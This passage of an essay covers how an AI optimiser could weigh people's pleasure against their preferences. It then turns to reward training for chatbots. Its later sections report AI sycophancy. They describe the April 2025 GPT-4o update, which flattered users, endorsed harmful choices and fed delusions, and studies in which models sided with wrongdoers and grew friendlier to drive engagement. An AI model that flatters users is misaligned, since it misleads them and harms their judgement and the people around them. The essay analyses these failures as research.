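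Someone who is unsure which view is right also needs a way to compare the views. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person equally confident in three views, one unbounded and two bounded. The unbounded view values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 of the best future and the other two value it at 0.8, so the average is just over half. This average assumes that all three views agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best future. To test other assumptions, they compare a cautious plan, which gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a riskier one that gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The cautious plan is far better under the original assumption and slightly better if the three views are scaled to have equal variance. On a scale built by comparing the views in pairs, the risky plan is much better. So, depending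 on how she compares the views, a person could reasonably reject Armstrong's claim that shifting q isn't worth risking survival.

Aiming for a narrow target can make hitting it likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet powered flight is common because engineers aimed for it. An optimiser aims for the objective its designer gave it, so its aiming helps only if that objective is nearly right.

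A future can also be worth a tiny fraction of the best one and still be very good. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, one of the two essayists warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best must be barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that. On a linear view, then, a middle weight could avoid disaster, give everyone a wonderful life and still lose almost all the value of the best future.

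### Dividing resources instead of weighting goals

The hardest conflicts may be between different kinds of minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into well-being. Some might feel pleasures as intense as the worst torments. Others might have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

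Suppose that one unit of resources can produce 1,000 units of pleasure in euphoric minds with no satisfied preferences, 1,000 units of preference satisfaction in star-lovers who feel nothing, or 10 units of pleasure and 10 of preference satisfaction in people. If preference satisfaction has weight q and pleasure has weight 1−q, the euphoric minds score 1,000(1−q), the star-lovers 1,000q and the people 10. At least one of the two non-human options always scores 500 or more, so an optimiser that maximises the total score across all minds gives people nothing at any weight.

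Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that avoids this by giving the vast majority of resources to digital minds and a small share to humans, according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*. Because digital minds could make the world enormously richer, both sides might accept this, whether or not it is morally the right outcome to aim for. If total wealth grew a millionfold and humans kept 0.01% of it, they would have a hundred times today's total wealth, and the digital minds would give up only one ten-thousandth of the new total.

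An optimiser with a weighted objective puts each unit of resources wherever it raises the combined score most, so a party that uses resources inefficiently can end up with none. If each party instead owns a share of the resources, it keeps that share however inefficiently it uses it. Shares also require no common scale. Doubling the unit in which pleasure is measured changes what a weighted optimiser does, but not who owns 5% of the resources.

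With the earlier curves, an optimiser that gives preferences a 5% weight always spends less than 5% of its resources on them if p is above 1.

| p | Preferences satisfied with a 5% weight | Preferences satisfied with a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 72% | 74% |

Of these three cases, a guaranteed share adds most at p = 2, where it satisfies about four times as much of what people want as the weight does. It adds little at p = 10, and it secures only 5% at p = 1, where the weight secures nothing. A share would therefore more reliably give each preference the "positive traction" that Armstrong wanted. But anyone who accepts the 5% weight would consider the outcome less efficient, because resources would stay with preferences when they could raise the weighted score more elsewhere.

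Dividing resources works better between groups than within one person, because groups can take different planets, while the woman's pleasure and her projects share one brain and often need the same hours. She may also have preferences about what happens on other people's shares. If she wants no euphoric circuits to exist anywhere, owning a planet without them doesn't satisfy that preference.

Someone must also decide how large the shares should be. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate the claim that one digital mind could benefit from resources more than any human with the claim that digital minds could outweigh humans by being far more numerous. The difference matters for a fair division. A trillion digital minds that each benefit about as much as a human have a strong claim to most of the resources because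 there are so many of them, but a single mind that benefits a trillion times as much has the same claim only if fairness depends on total benefit.

The parties could bargain over the shares instead. Shulman and Bostrom consider setting the weights on different beings' preferences this way, and note that it would stop super-beneficiaries from dominating beyond their bargaining power. But they think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right", and it offers no guidance to those who want to help beings with nothing to bargain with.

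## Alternatives to the weighted sum

A designer can avoid adding pleasure to preference satisfaction by giving each its own share of the resources, or can keep a single objective and change how it combines the two. Two extreme outcomes are a good test of any such combination rule. If a woman lies on a bliss loop and gets nothing she wants, Up = 0 and Uh = 1. If she gets everything she wants but is miserable, Up = 1 and Uh = 0. Suppose an ordinary life would give her 0.45 of each. Armstrong's sum scores that life at 0.45 whatever the weight, but it always scores at least one of the extremes at 0.5 or more, so the optimiser never chooses the ordinary life.

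Adding utilities still has much in its favour, including a supporting theorem. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which concerns groups of people who want different things, describes adding as the most commonly accepted way to combine utilities, and one that can seem obvious and neutral between theories.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that the good of a society is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem is about gambles, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its assumptions roughly as follows:

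1. The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory, so a gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys it too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

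The proof doesn't depend on the members being people, so a pleasure advocate and a preference advocate can take their place. The third assumption then means that anything better for one component of a person's good, and no worse for the other, is better for her. Her good is therefore a·Up + b·Uh plus a constant. Dividing by a + b gives Armstrong's formula, with q = a/(a + b).

The theorem holds because expected utility is linear in probability. An even mixture of two gambles therefore has the average of their scores on each advocate's ranking and on the overall ranking. If the two advocates' expected scores determine a gamble's overall score, the overall score must be a weighted sum of them.

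In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, the second half of the third assumption requires both weights to be positive, which excludes q = 0 and q = 1. Without it, a weight can be zero. The full theorem still allows any q between 0 and 1, just as Harsanyi's original version allowed some people to count for more than others.

Suppose the designer multiplies the two terms instead of adding them. The optimiser can give the woman a life that scores 0.4 on each term for certain, or toss a coin between the bliss loop and the miserable life. Each advocate prefers the coin toss because it has an expected score of 0.5 on their term. But both outcomes of the toss have a product of zero, so an optimiser that maximises the expected product chooses the certain life, against the wishes of both advocates. The designer could instead multiply the expected scores, which gives 0.25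 for the coin toss and 0.16 for the certain life. But the optimiser then ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which violates the second assumption.

It is hard to justify denying a group of people a gamble that each of them would choose, but within one person the advocates are imaginary, and the woman gets one of two terrible lives however the coin lands. Greaves notes that people who think equality between persons is good in itself have a principled reason to reject the third assumption. Anyone who thinks balance *within* a life is good in itself has a similar reason.

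The second assumption is also open to doubt, because it requires a complete ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Suppose the woman can't rank a year with her sister against a year of feeling rested. If the two were equally good, adding one pleasant afternoon to either year would make it the better one. If she still can't rank them after that addition, her ranking is incomplete, and no weighted sum can represent it.

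Someone who accepts all three assumptions still has to decide what to add up. Harsanyi's utilities only describe attitudes to gambles, and the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that they might not measure well-being. The philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. For example, a pleasure advocate might be indifferent between 25 units of pleasure for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. A utility equal to the square root of pleasure would fit this preference, since √25 is half of √100.

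Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity, so the dispute is about language. That may clear Harsanyi of a mistake, but a designer still has to choose a quantity. Harsanyi's assumptions allow an optimiser to add either the terms for preference satisfaction and pleasure themselves or their square roots. Suppose each gain in preference satisfaction reduces pleasure by the same amount, and preference satisfaction has a weight of q = 51%. Adding the terms themselves then gives people everything they want and no pleasure, while adding their square roots gives them 52% of the maximum preference satisfaction and 48% of the maximum pleasure.

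### The minimum

A rule that guarantees some of each is to maximise whichever term is lower:

U = min(Up, Uh)

The maximin rule scores a life by the lower of its two components, preference satisfaction and hedonic welfare. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know which position in society they would occupy would choose a similar rule. Maximin scores both the bliss loop and the miserable life at 0 and the ordinary life at 0.45. When raising one component lowers the other by the same amount, it gives each half of the maximum.

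Maximising the lower term ignores the higher one. It ranks a life with 0.51 of both preference satisfaction and pleasure above a life with 0.50 of preference satisfaction and 0.95 of pleasure, so the woman would lose almost half her pleasure for a gain she might not notice. The rule does worst when one term can't rise above a low level. Suppose the father whose daughter drowned can never score above 0.2 for preferences. Once his pleasure reaches 0.2, more pleasure doesn't improve his score, so the optimiser has no reason to treat his toothache. Using the higher term to break ties would get the tooth treated, but the woman would still lose 0.44 of pleasure, because her two options aren't tied.

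Armstrong proposed a softer version. He felt comfortable adding up his concern for existential risk and his concern for poverty, even if that led him to work on only one of them. But he also valued being generous and reading interesting books, and there he would have complained if he had ended up never doing one of them again. For values about the sort of person he wanted to be, he suggested something like a smooth minimum. With pleasure and preferences in place of books and generosity, it is

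U = [λp·e^(−Up)·Up + λh·e^(−Uh)·Uh] / [e^(−Up) + e^(−Uh)]

The λs are weights. Because e^(−U) shrinks as U grows, the lower U has more influence, but the higher one still has some. Armstrong also told Dai that a smooth minimum might be better than the weighted sum for combining pleasure and preferences.

How smooth it is depends on the units. With equal weights of 1 and scores from 0 to 1, the bliss loop scores 0.27. On a scale from 0 to 10 it scores about 0.0005, practically the same as under the plain minimum. On the longer scale, extra pleasure can also lower the total. If preferences are at 2, raising pleasure from 3 to 5 reduces the score from 2.27 to 2.14, because the higher term loses influence faster than it grows. (This can happen only when the terms are more than one unit apart.)

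The effect of the weights also depends strangely on the scale. Suppose the terms compete one for one, with a weight of 5% on preferences (λp) and 95% on pleasure (λh). On the scale from 0 to 1, preferences get about a quarter of the maximum. On the scale from 0 to 10 they get about 60%, more than pleasure does, because the optimiser keeps pleasure lower to make the heavily weighted term the more influential one. These are faults in a sketch, since Armstrong wrote only that he would want "something like" this formula.

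A designer can avoid the perverse effect of extra pleasure by maximising −e^(−Up) − e^(−Uh), which always rises when either Up or Uh does. But the result still depends on the units. With weights of 5% on preference satisfaction and 95% on hedonic welfare, this rule produces no preference satisfaction when both are measured from 0 to 1, and 35% of the maximum when both are measured from 0 to 10.

### The weighted product

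Multiplying the terms solves the problem of units:

U = Up^q · Uh^(1−q)

The logarithm of the weighted product is q·ln Up + (1−q)·ln Uh, so maximising the product is the same as maximising a weighted sum of logarithms. Doubling the unit of pleasure multiplies every outcome's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. At any weight strictly between 0 and 1, the bliss loop and the miserable life both score 0, and the ordinary life scores 0.45.

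Where pleasure and preference satisfaction trade off one for one, a weighted product with a 5% weight on preferences gives them 5% of the resources and 5% of the maximum satisfaction, whereas the weighted sum gives them nothing. On the curved frontiers, the optimiser still spends exactly 5% of its resources on preferences, so using the product is equivalent to giving them a fixed share. That share would stay the same if the optimiser found a way to produce a thousand times as much pleasure from every unit of resources.

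The drawback of a product is that it needs a meaningful zero point on each scale. Narens and Skyrms discuss Adam and Eve, who compare how much Adam would lose by doing some washing with how much Eve would gain by not doing it. The zero points of their scales drop out of that comparison, so only the units are a problem. In a product, the units drop out and the zero points matter. If the designer adds 1 to every pleasure score, a 5% weight gives preferences 10% of the resources instead of 5%. If the designer adds 1 to every preference score instead, preferences get no resources, because even the bliss loop now counts as satisfying them fairly well.

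If neutral feeling is set at zero, its natural place, suffering becomes a negative number. Multiplying two negative scores gives a positive one, so a life at −5 on preferences and −4 on feeling scores 20, while a life at +3 and +4 scores only 12. A sum of logarithms is undefined for negative values. The designer could count every negative value as zero, but then an hour of agony is no worse than an hour of boredom, and no amount of preference satisfaction can justify a life that is slightly unpleasant on balance. The optimiser would reject a rather tiring year spent nursing a sister, even for a woman who would gladly accept it.

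Wentworth's complaint applies again if the zero is set at the worst possible agony. The earlier choice was between a mildly unhappy life, at −2, in which a person gets more of what she wants, and a pleasant one, at +5. If the worst agony is −100, the two feelings score 98 and 105 from the new zero, a difference of only about 7%. The unhappy life then scores higher overall whenever q is above about 0.23, almost the same threshold as for a sum that rescales each term by its full range.

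Bargaining theory suggests another zero: what each party would get if the talks failed. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over this point. *Intuitions of Compromise* calls this approach "contractualist", because it looks for an outcome the parties could agree to. In the woman's case, this point might be her life as it is now, which would prevent the optimiser from making her worse off on either term.

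But this favours whichever term is already higher. Suppose a depressed man scores 0.6 on preferences, going by his choices, and 0.1 on pleasure, and could have any mixture that adds up to 1. With equal weights, the rule splits the remaining 0.3 evenly and leaves him at 0.75 and 0.25. A cheerful man who rarely gets his way, with scores of 0.1 and 0.6, would end up at 0.25 and 0.75, even though the same mixtures were available to him.

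When one score is near zero, a product can also favour large sacrifices for tiny gains. Doubling a preference score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. At equal weights, the optimiser would let pleasure fall from 0.8 to 0.41 to raise the preference score from 0.001 to 0.002.

### A floor under suffering

A designer who worries mainly about misery could set a minimum level of feeling and let preferences decide everything above it:

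maximise Up, subject to Uh ≥ f

A floor may be closer to what Armstrong had in mind than his own formula is. His descriptions of life at 5% and at 95% fit a floor better than they fit a constant exchange rate, with the floor set higher at 5% and low at 95%.

A floor needs no exchange rate, and the pleasure scale only has to put feelings in the right order. The miserable life fails the test, so the self-punisher can't have his punishment, however sincerely he wants it. The bliss loop passes, but it scores zero on preferences, so the optimiser picks something else. (The same device works in reverse. An optimiser that maximised pleasure but could never operate on anyone who refused would leave Kaufman's holdouts alone.)

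Above the floor, however, pleasure counts only if people's preferences include it. On the p = 10 frontier, for example, a person can have 93% of both terms. With the floor at 30% of maximum pleasure, the optimiser raises preference satisfaction from 93% to almost exactly 100% by letting pleasure fall to 30%. An optimiser maximising an evenly weighted sum would not make that trade.

When someone's hedonic welfare is below the floor, only their feelings count. A dying man may be in so much pain that no treatment can raise his welfare to the floor. If the optimiser must get him as close as possible, it will sedate him for the slightest relief, although he wants to stay awake and talk to his children. Uncertainty causes a similar problem, because nearly every worthwhile action carries some risk of making somebody miserable. If the optimiser must first minimise that risk, people's preferences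 matter only in choosing between equally safe plans.

The rules differ most when gaining a unit of pleasure means losing a unit of preference satisfaction. In the table, the sum and the product both give preferences a 5% weight.

| Rule | Preferences | Pleasure | Changes of scale that don't affect the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0% | 100% | Moving either zero |
| Weighted product | 5% | 95% | Changing either unit |
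| Unweighted minimum | 50% | 50% | Only the same change to both scales |
| Floor at 30% of pleasure | 70% | 30% | Moving the zero or changing the unit, if the floor moves too |

None of these rules prevents engineered contentment, because the optimiser could alter a person to love sorting buttons, and that person would score full marks on both preference satisfaction and hedonic welfare.

### Hybrid theories of well-being

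Philosophers have reached similar rules by asking what is good for a person. Parfit suggested in 1984 that hedonists and objective list theorists were each half right. Pleasure in worthless things might have little or no value, and so might knowledge or love without pleasure, but enjoying knowledge or love would be good for a person. Shelly Kagan developed a related view in 2009, on which well-being consists in enjoying things that are objectively good.

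Neither of these theories is quite a mixture of pleasure and preference satisfaction, since their second ingredient is objective value. But one can build an analogous theory in which a thing is good for someone only if she both wants it and enjoys it. If wᵢ is how much she wants a thing she actually has, and hᵢ is how much she enjoys it, the value of her life is

Σ wᵢhᵢ

The item-by-item rule differs from multiplying the totals. Suppose someone restores the woman's boat without her ever finding out, while she spends her days enjoying television she never cared about. Her total preference satisfaction and total pleasure are both positive, and so is their product. But she enjoys nothing she wanted, so her life scores zero under the item-by-item rule. Under the same rule, the father gets nothing from the forged letters, which many people will welcome. He also gets nothing if his daughter is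 alive and well but he never hears of it, which a desire theorist will reject.

This theory, which requires both pleasure and a satisfied desire for anything to be good, has trouble with pleasures people didn't already want. A baby enjoying a warm bath may not have wanted one, and an adult can enjoy the smell of bread from a bakery he didn't know was there. It seems odd to say that these pleasures do them no good. Pain is a harder problem, because if it is bad only when it comes with a frustrated desire, a self-punisher's misery isn't bad for him, since he wants it. Kagan has written separately about what makes a life go badly, and a defender of the theory could count suffering as bad in itself while still requiring both pleasure and a satisfied desire for anything good. The self-punisher's misery would then be bad for him, but the theory would be less unified.

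Christopher Woodard's 2015 survey shows that requiring both ingredients is only one way to build a hybrid theory. In 2012, Alexander Sarch argued that the simplest theory with several components fails, and he favoured what he called a Discount/Inflation Theory, in which one component scales the value of another up or down. With pleasure and preferences, one might multiply Uh by a factor that runs from 0.5, when a person gets nothing she wants, to 1.5, when she gets everything. The bliss loop would then be worth 0.5 instead of 1, and an equally pleasant life in which she got everything she wanted would be worth 1.5.

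The factor gives the wrong result when welfare is negative. A life at −10 would be worth −5 if all the person's wants were frustrated and −15 if they were all satisfied, so the optimiser would improve its score by frustrating a miserable person's wants. Reversing the factor below neutral fixes this, but at exactly neutral the score is zero whatever the factor, so satisfying the wants of a person who feels neither good nor bad adds nothing.

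Tomasik's hybrid view directly counts the support for a preference among neurons, with extra weight for the parts of the brain that feel. He describes a decision as an election in which some groups of neurons vote for sleep, say, and others for staying up to answer a comment. If staying up wins by 55% to 45%, the preference for it is weak because its net support is only 10%. The number of neurons voting also matters. When a hand is in scalding water, a great many neurons vote strongly to take it out, so that preference is much more important than one with lopsided support among a few neurons.

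This is still a weighted sum, but it adds up parts of a brain instead of people, and it can override the person whose brain it is. Tomasik imagines that your neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but that you refuse. He calls forcing the kick on you "neural authoritarianism", and he intuitively opposes it. He also warns that outsiders may judge people's interests less accurately than people do themselves, and that the power to override people causes resentment and encourages corruption.

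He would be more inclined to stop someone in the reverse case, where she wants the kick and the trip but her neurons would suffer more from the kick than they would enjoy the rides. So he would respect a refusal that makes her miss out on pleasure, but perhaps not a choice that brings her more pain than enjoyment. A sum of votes treats these two mistakes alike if they are equally large. His intuitions fit a rule that gives suffering extra weight or limits how much of it is allowed.

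### Agents with more than one objective

Computer scientists have built agents that follow some of these rules, though only in very simple worlds. Peter Vamplew and colleagues designed an agent that first raises its safety score to a threshold, which works like a floor, and then maximises its performance on the task. They found that it could balance the two objectives, but during learning it sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of missing the threshold was too high.

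Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, compared this agent with several that had no threshold. Their most successful rule transforms each objective's score x and then adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Unlike a plain logarithm, this formula works for negative scores. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective takes a gain of about 4.6 on another, and offsetting a loss of 3 takes a gain of about 194 million. So the formula rules out large losses almost as strictly as a floor would, but still allows small losses to be traded for gains.

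Smith and colleagues trained the agents on four small grid tasks. Two involved carrying bottles to a destination, with a risk of dropping one whenever the agent held two. The agent could pick up a dropped bottle in one of these tasks, but in the other the bottle broke. In the third task, the agent had to push a box out of its way. It could quickly push the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck, or take a longer route that it could reverse. In the fourth, the agent could walk round a corridor in ten moves, go through some doors and leave them open in six, or go through and close them behind it in eight. The designers wanted it to close the doors.

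Every agent eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison was about the mistakes they made during training. With breakable bottles and the original rewards, the new rule averaged 5.57 and the threshold agent 2.55. The two were close on the other three tasks, and the threshold agent did slightly better with the doors. Smith and colleagues found no clear best performer, though the new rule did well across the widest range of conditions.

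They also repeated each task with one of the two rewards multiplied or divided by 10 or 100, to test how much the units matter. The new rule performed well when they enlarged the reward for performance. On the doors task with a hundredfold increase, it averaged 4.94, while an agent that used 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well as losses fell to −27.93. But when they divided the penalty for trapping the box by 100, every agent did badly, including the one with a threshold. A designer who uses a non-linear rule therefore still has to find a sensible scale for the rewards.

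The experiments' measure of success was itself a weighted sum, in which one unit of safety was worth between 10 and 50 units of performance, depending on the task. The experiments can therefore show that an agent with a non-linear objective makes fewer mistakes as judged by a sum, but not that its objective represents human values better than a sum does. None of the tasks involved anyone's pleasure or preferences. In a later journal version, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas added a foraging task with a new resource that the agent could not use up. The agent with the new rule collected more of this resource and lost very little of the old one.

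The 2021 paper also discusses an agent that has many objectives and judges each action by its worst effect on any of them. If each action had an independent 5% chance of harming each of 40 objectives, only about 13% of actions would harm none. When no such action is available, doing nothing scores best, which Smith and colleagues call decision paralysis. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help whenever its cautious rule rejects an action that a simple sum would have chosen and the agent has no other usable plan.

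In 2025 Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models long simulated tasks that called for balance, such as keeping a quantity near a target or serving two goals with diminishing returns. The models often managed well at first, then began to push a single quantity higher and higher, and usually did not recover. The results suggest that a model can understand an instruction to balance two goals and still stop following it after many steps. They don't count against using a product or a floor, because nobody had trained the models on either rule.

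## What today's AI assistants are trained to satisfy

To train assistants for conversation and advice, AI companies rely heavily on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. They do not use Armstrong's formula, a product or a floor. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models. The company takes a model that has learned to continue text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then gives the model a prompt, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

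People can't score every answer during training, so developers usually ask raters to choose between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The most common one, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B as

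P(A) = e^(βU(A)) / [e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B))]

Here U is how much raters value an answer, and β is how reliably they pick the one they value more. If β is 1 and 73% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If 95% prefer it, the gap is about 3 points.

This is close to the naive preference view, because the reward model learns only how often people choose an answer, not why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preference data mixes people's values with addictions, social pressure and passing fads. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the data looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. Developers can reduce the problem by telling paid raters what to look for, such as accuracy, but users who click a thumbs-up button follow no such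 instructions.

In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a more basic ambiguity. They showed that behaviour can't rule out the possibility that people are trying to get what they *least* want, even if we favour simpler explanations. In the formula above, reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so the same clicks fit a rater who reliably picks the better answer and one who reliably picks the worse. Developers sensibly assume that β is positive, but they can't learn this from the ratings.

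### Rating an answer and improving a life

Training on ratings resembles U(q) in that developers add up several terms and choose their weights. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. If each reward signal rᵢ scores an answer and has a weight wᵢ, a simple version of the objective is

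R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

But R scores an answer, whereas U(q) scores a whole outcome. If the woman with the leaking boat asks whether to sell it, she can rate the reply within a minute but may not regret the sale until spring. A rating also doesn't isolate either of Armstrong's terms, since she might click thumbs-up because the reply was useful or because it made her feel clever. None of the signals OpenAI lists measures how she feels over the following weeks.

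The rater may not be the person who gets the advice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes the researchers who trained an early OpenAI model this way, who acknowledged that they had aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. In Armstrong's terms, training on ratings most resembles q = 1, with Up reduced to a rater's immediate impression of an answer.

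### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default model was GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of memory, fresher data and users' feedback. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The updated model praised almost anything. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that it reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version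 the next day.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It relied on users' approval in deciding to release the update, as it had in training the model, and later called that decision wrong.

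OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' feedback scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

Honest: 0.8 − 0.3w

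Flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. A feedback signal with a weight of 25% would leave the honest answer ahead, by 0.725 to 0.6. If the developers added a second signal with the same bias and weight, the flattering answer would score higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, even though neither signal alone would change the result. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, though not all of them were reward signals.

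This looks like a case of misweighting, because the objective already included something that discouraged flattery but gave it too little influence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly attributes the episode to too much weight on satisfying users immediately. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't disclose the weights or what the primary signal measured. The episode also doesn't show which of Armstrong's terms had too much weight, because people both choose flattery and enjoy it, at least briefly.

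OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several default personalities. In its second account, three days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users seemed happy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

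### Do people prefer flattery?

The clearest evidence that ratings reward flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

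The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. After these live conversations, those who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of returning for similar advice 13% higher.

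Among participants who wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Participants often described the flattering models as objective or fair. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

These results show that people's approval of advice can rise as their judgement gets worse. They don't show that flattery makes people unhappier, because Cheng and colleagues measured judgements and intentions after a single interaction, not well-being. The study also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. When a user doesn't apologise, this also harms the other person, whose preferences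 and feelings aren't reflected in ratings of the chatbot.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Researchers have to follow the same people for longer to learn whether approval lasts. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They built five versions of a Llama model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it, and randomly assigned each participant to one version. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in becoming friends, while the coldest was formal and distant.

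In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the two kinds and stayed stable all month.

Meanwhile, attachment grew. People with friendly versions of the chatbot averaged 6 points higher on a measure of sadness when conversations ended, and that sadness increased over the month. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. This pattern resembles the separation of wanting from liking in addiction research, though it is much milder.

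The friendly versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones right after a conversation, but the advantage shrank with time. After a month, the two groups didn't differ detectably in emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or in loneliness and social connection. For emotional health, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so even a modest benefit or harm is unlikely. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

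Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting and liking rose together in 45% of participants, but 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person will want it more but like it less. If the conversations are also emotional, the estimate is one more for every 11 people.

The divergence is real but small. The friendly versions were still more engaging at the end of the month, and much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some people may also be in the 23% by chance, because their ratings fluctuated. The difference between the two kinds of chatbot is therefore better evidence than the percentage.

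Developers mostly collect ratings after single conversations, when a friendly chatbot has its greatest advantage. Moderately friendly versions scored best for engagement and produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming friendlier. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version that maximised engagement and attachment.

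### Loneliness and time online

In another four-week trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Each person used one of three versions (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and had one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice).

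People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. A developer who treated low dependence as a sign that users were doing well would have missed that they were lonelier. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, but showed less dependence once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the voice affected how long people talked.

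People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it. This is a correlation, since participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions that the researchers registered in advance, which were about voice and topic. Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot, the season or something else was responsible.

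A much larger experiment did remove the product. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports what happened when people left those platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The control group left for only the first week, so that both groups experienced deactivation. Northeastern University puts the number of participants at nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users.

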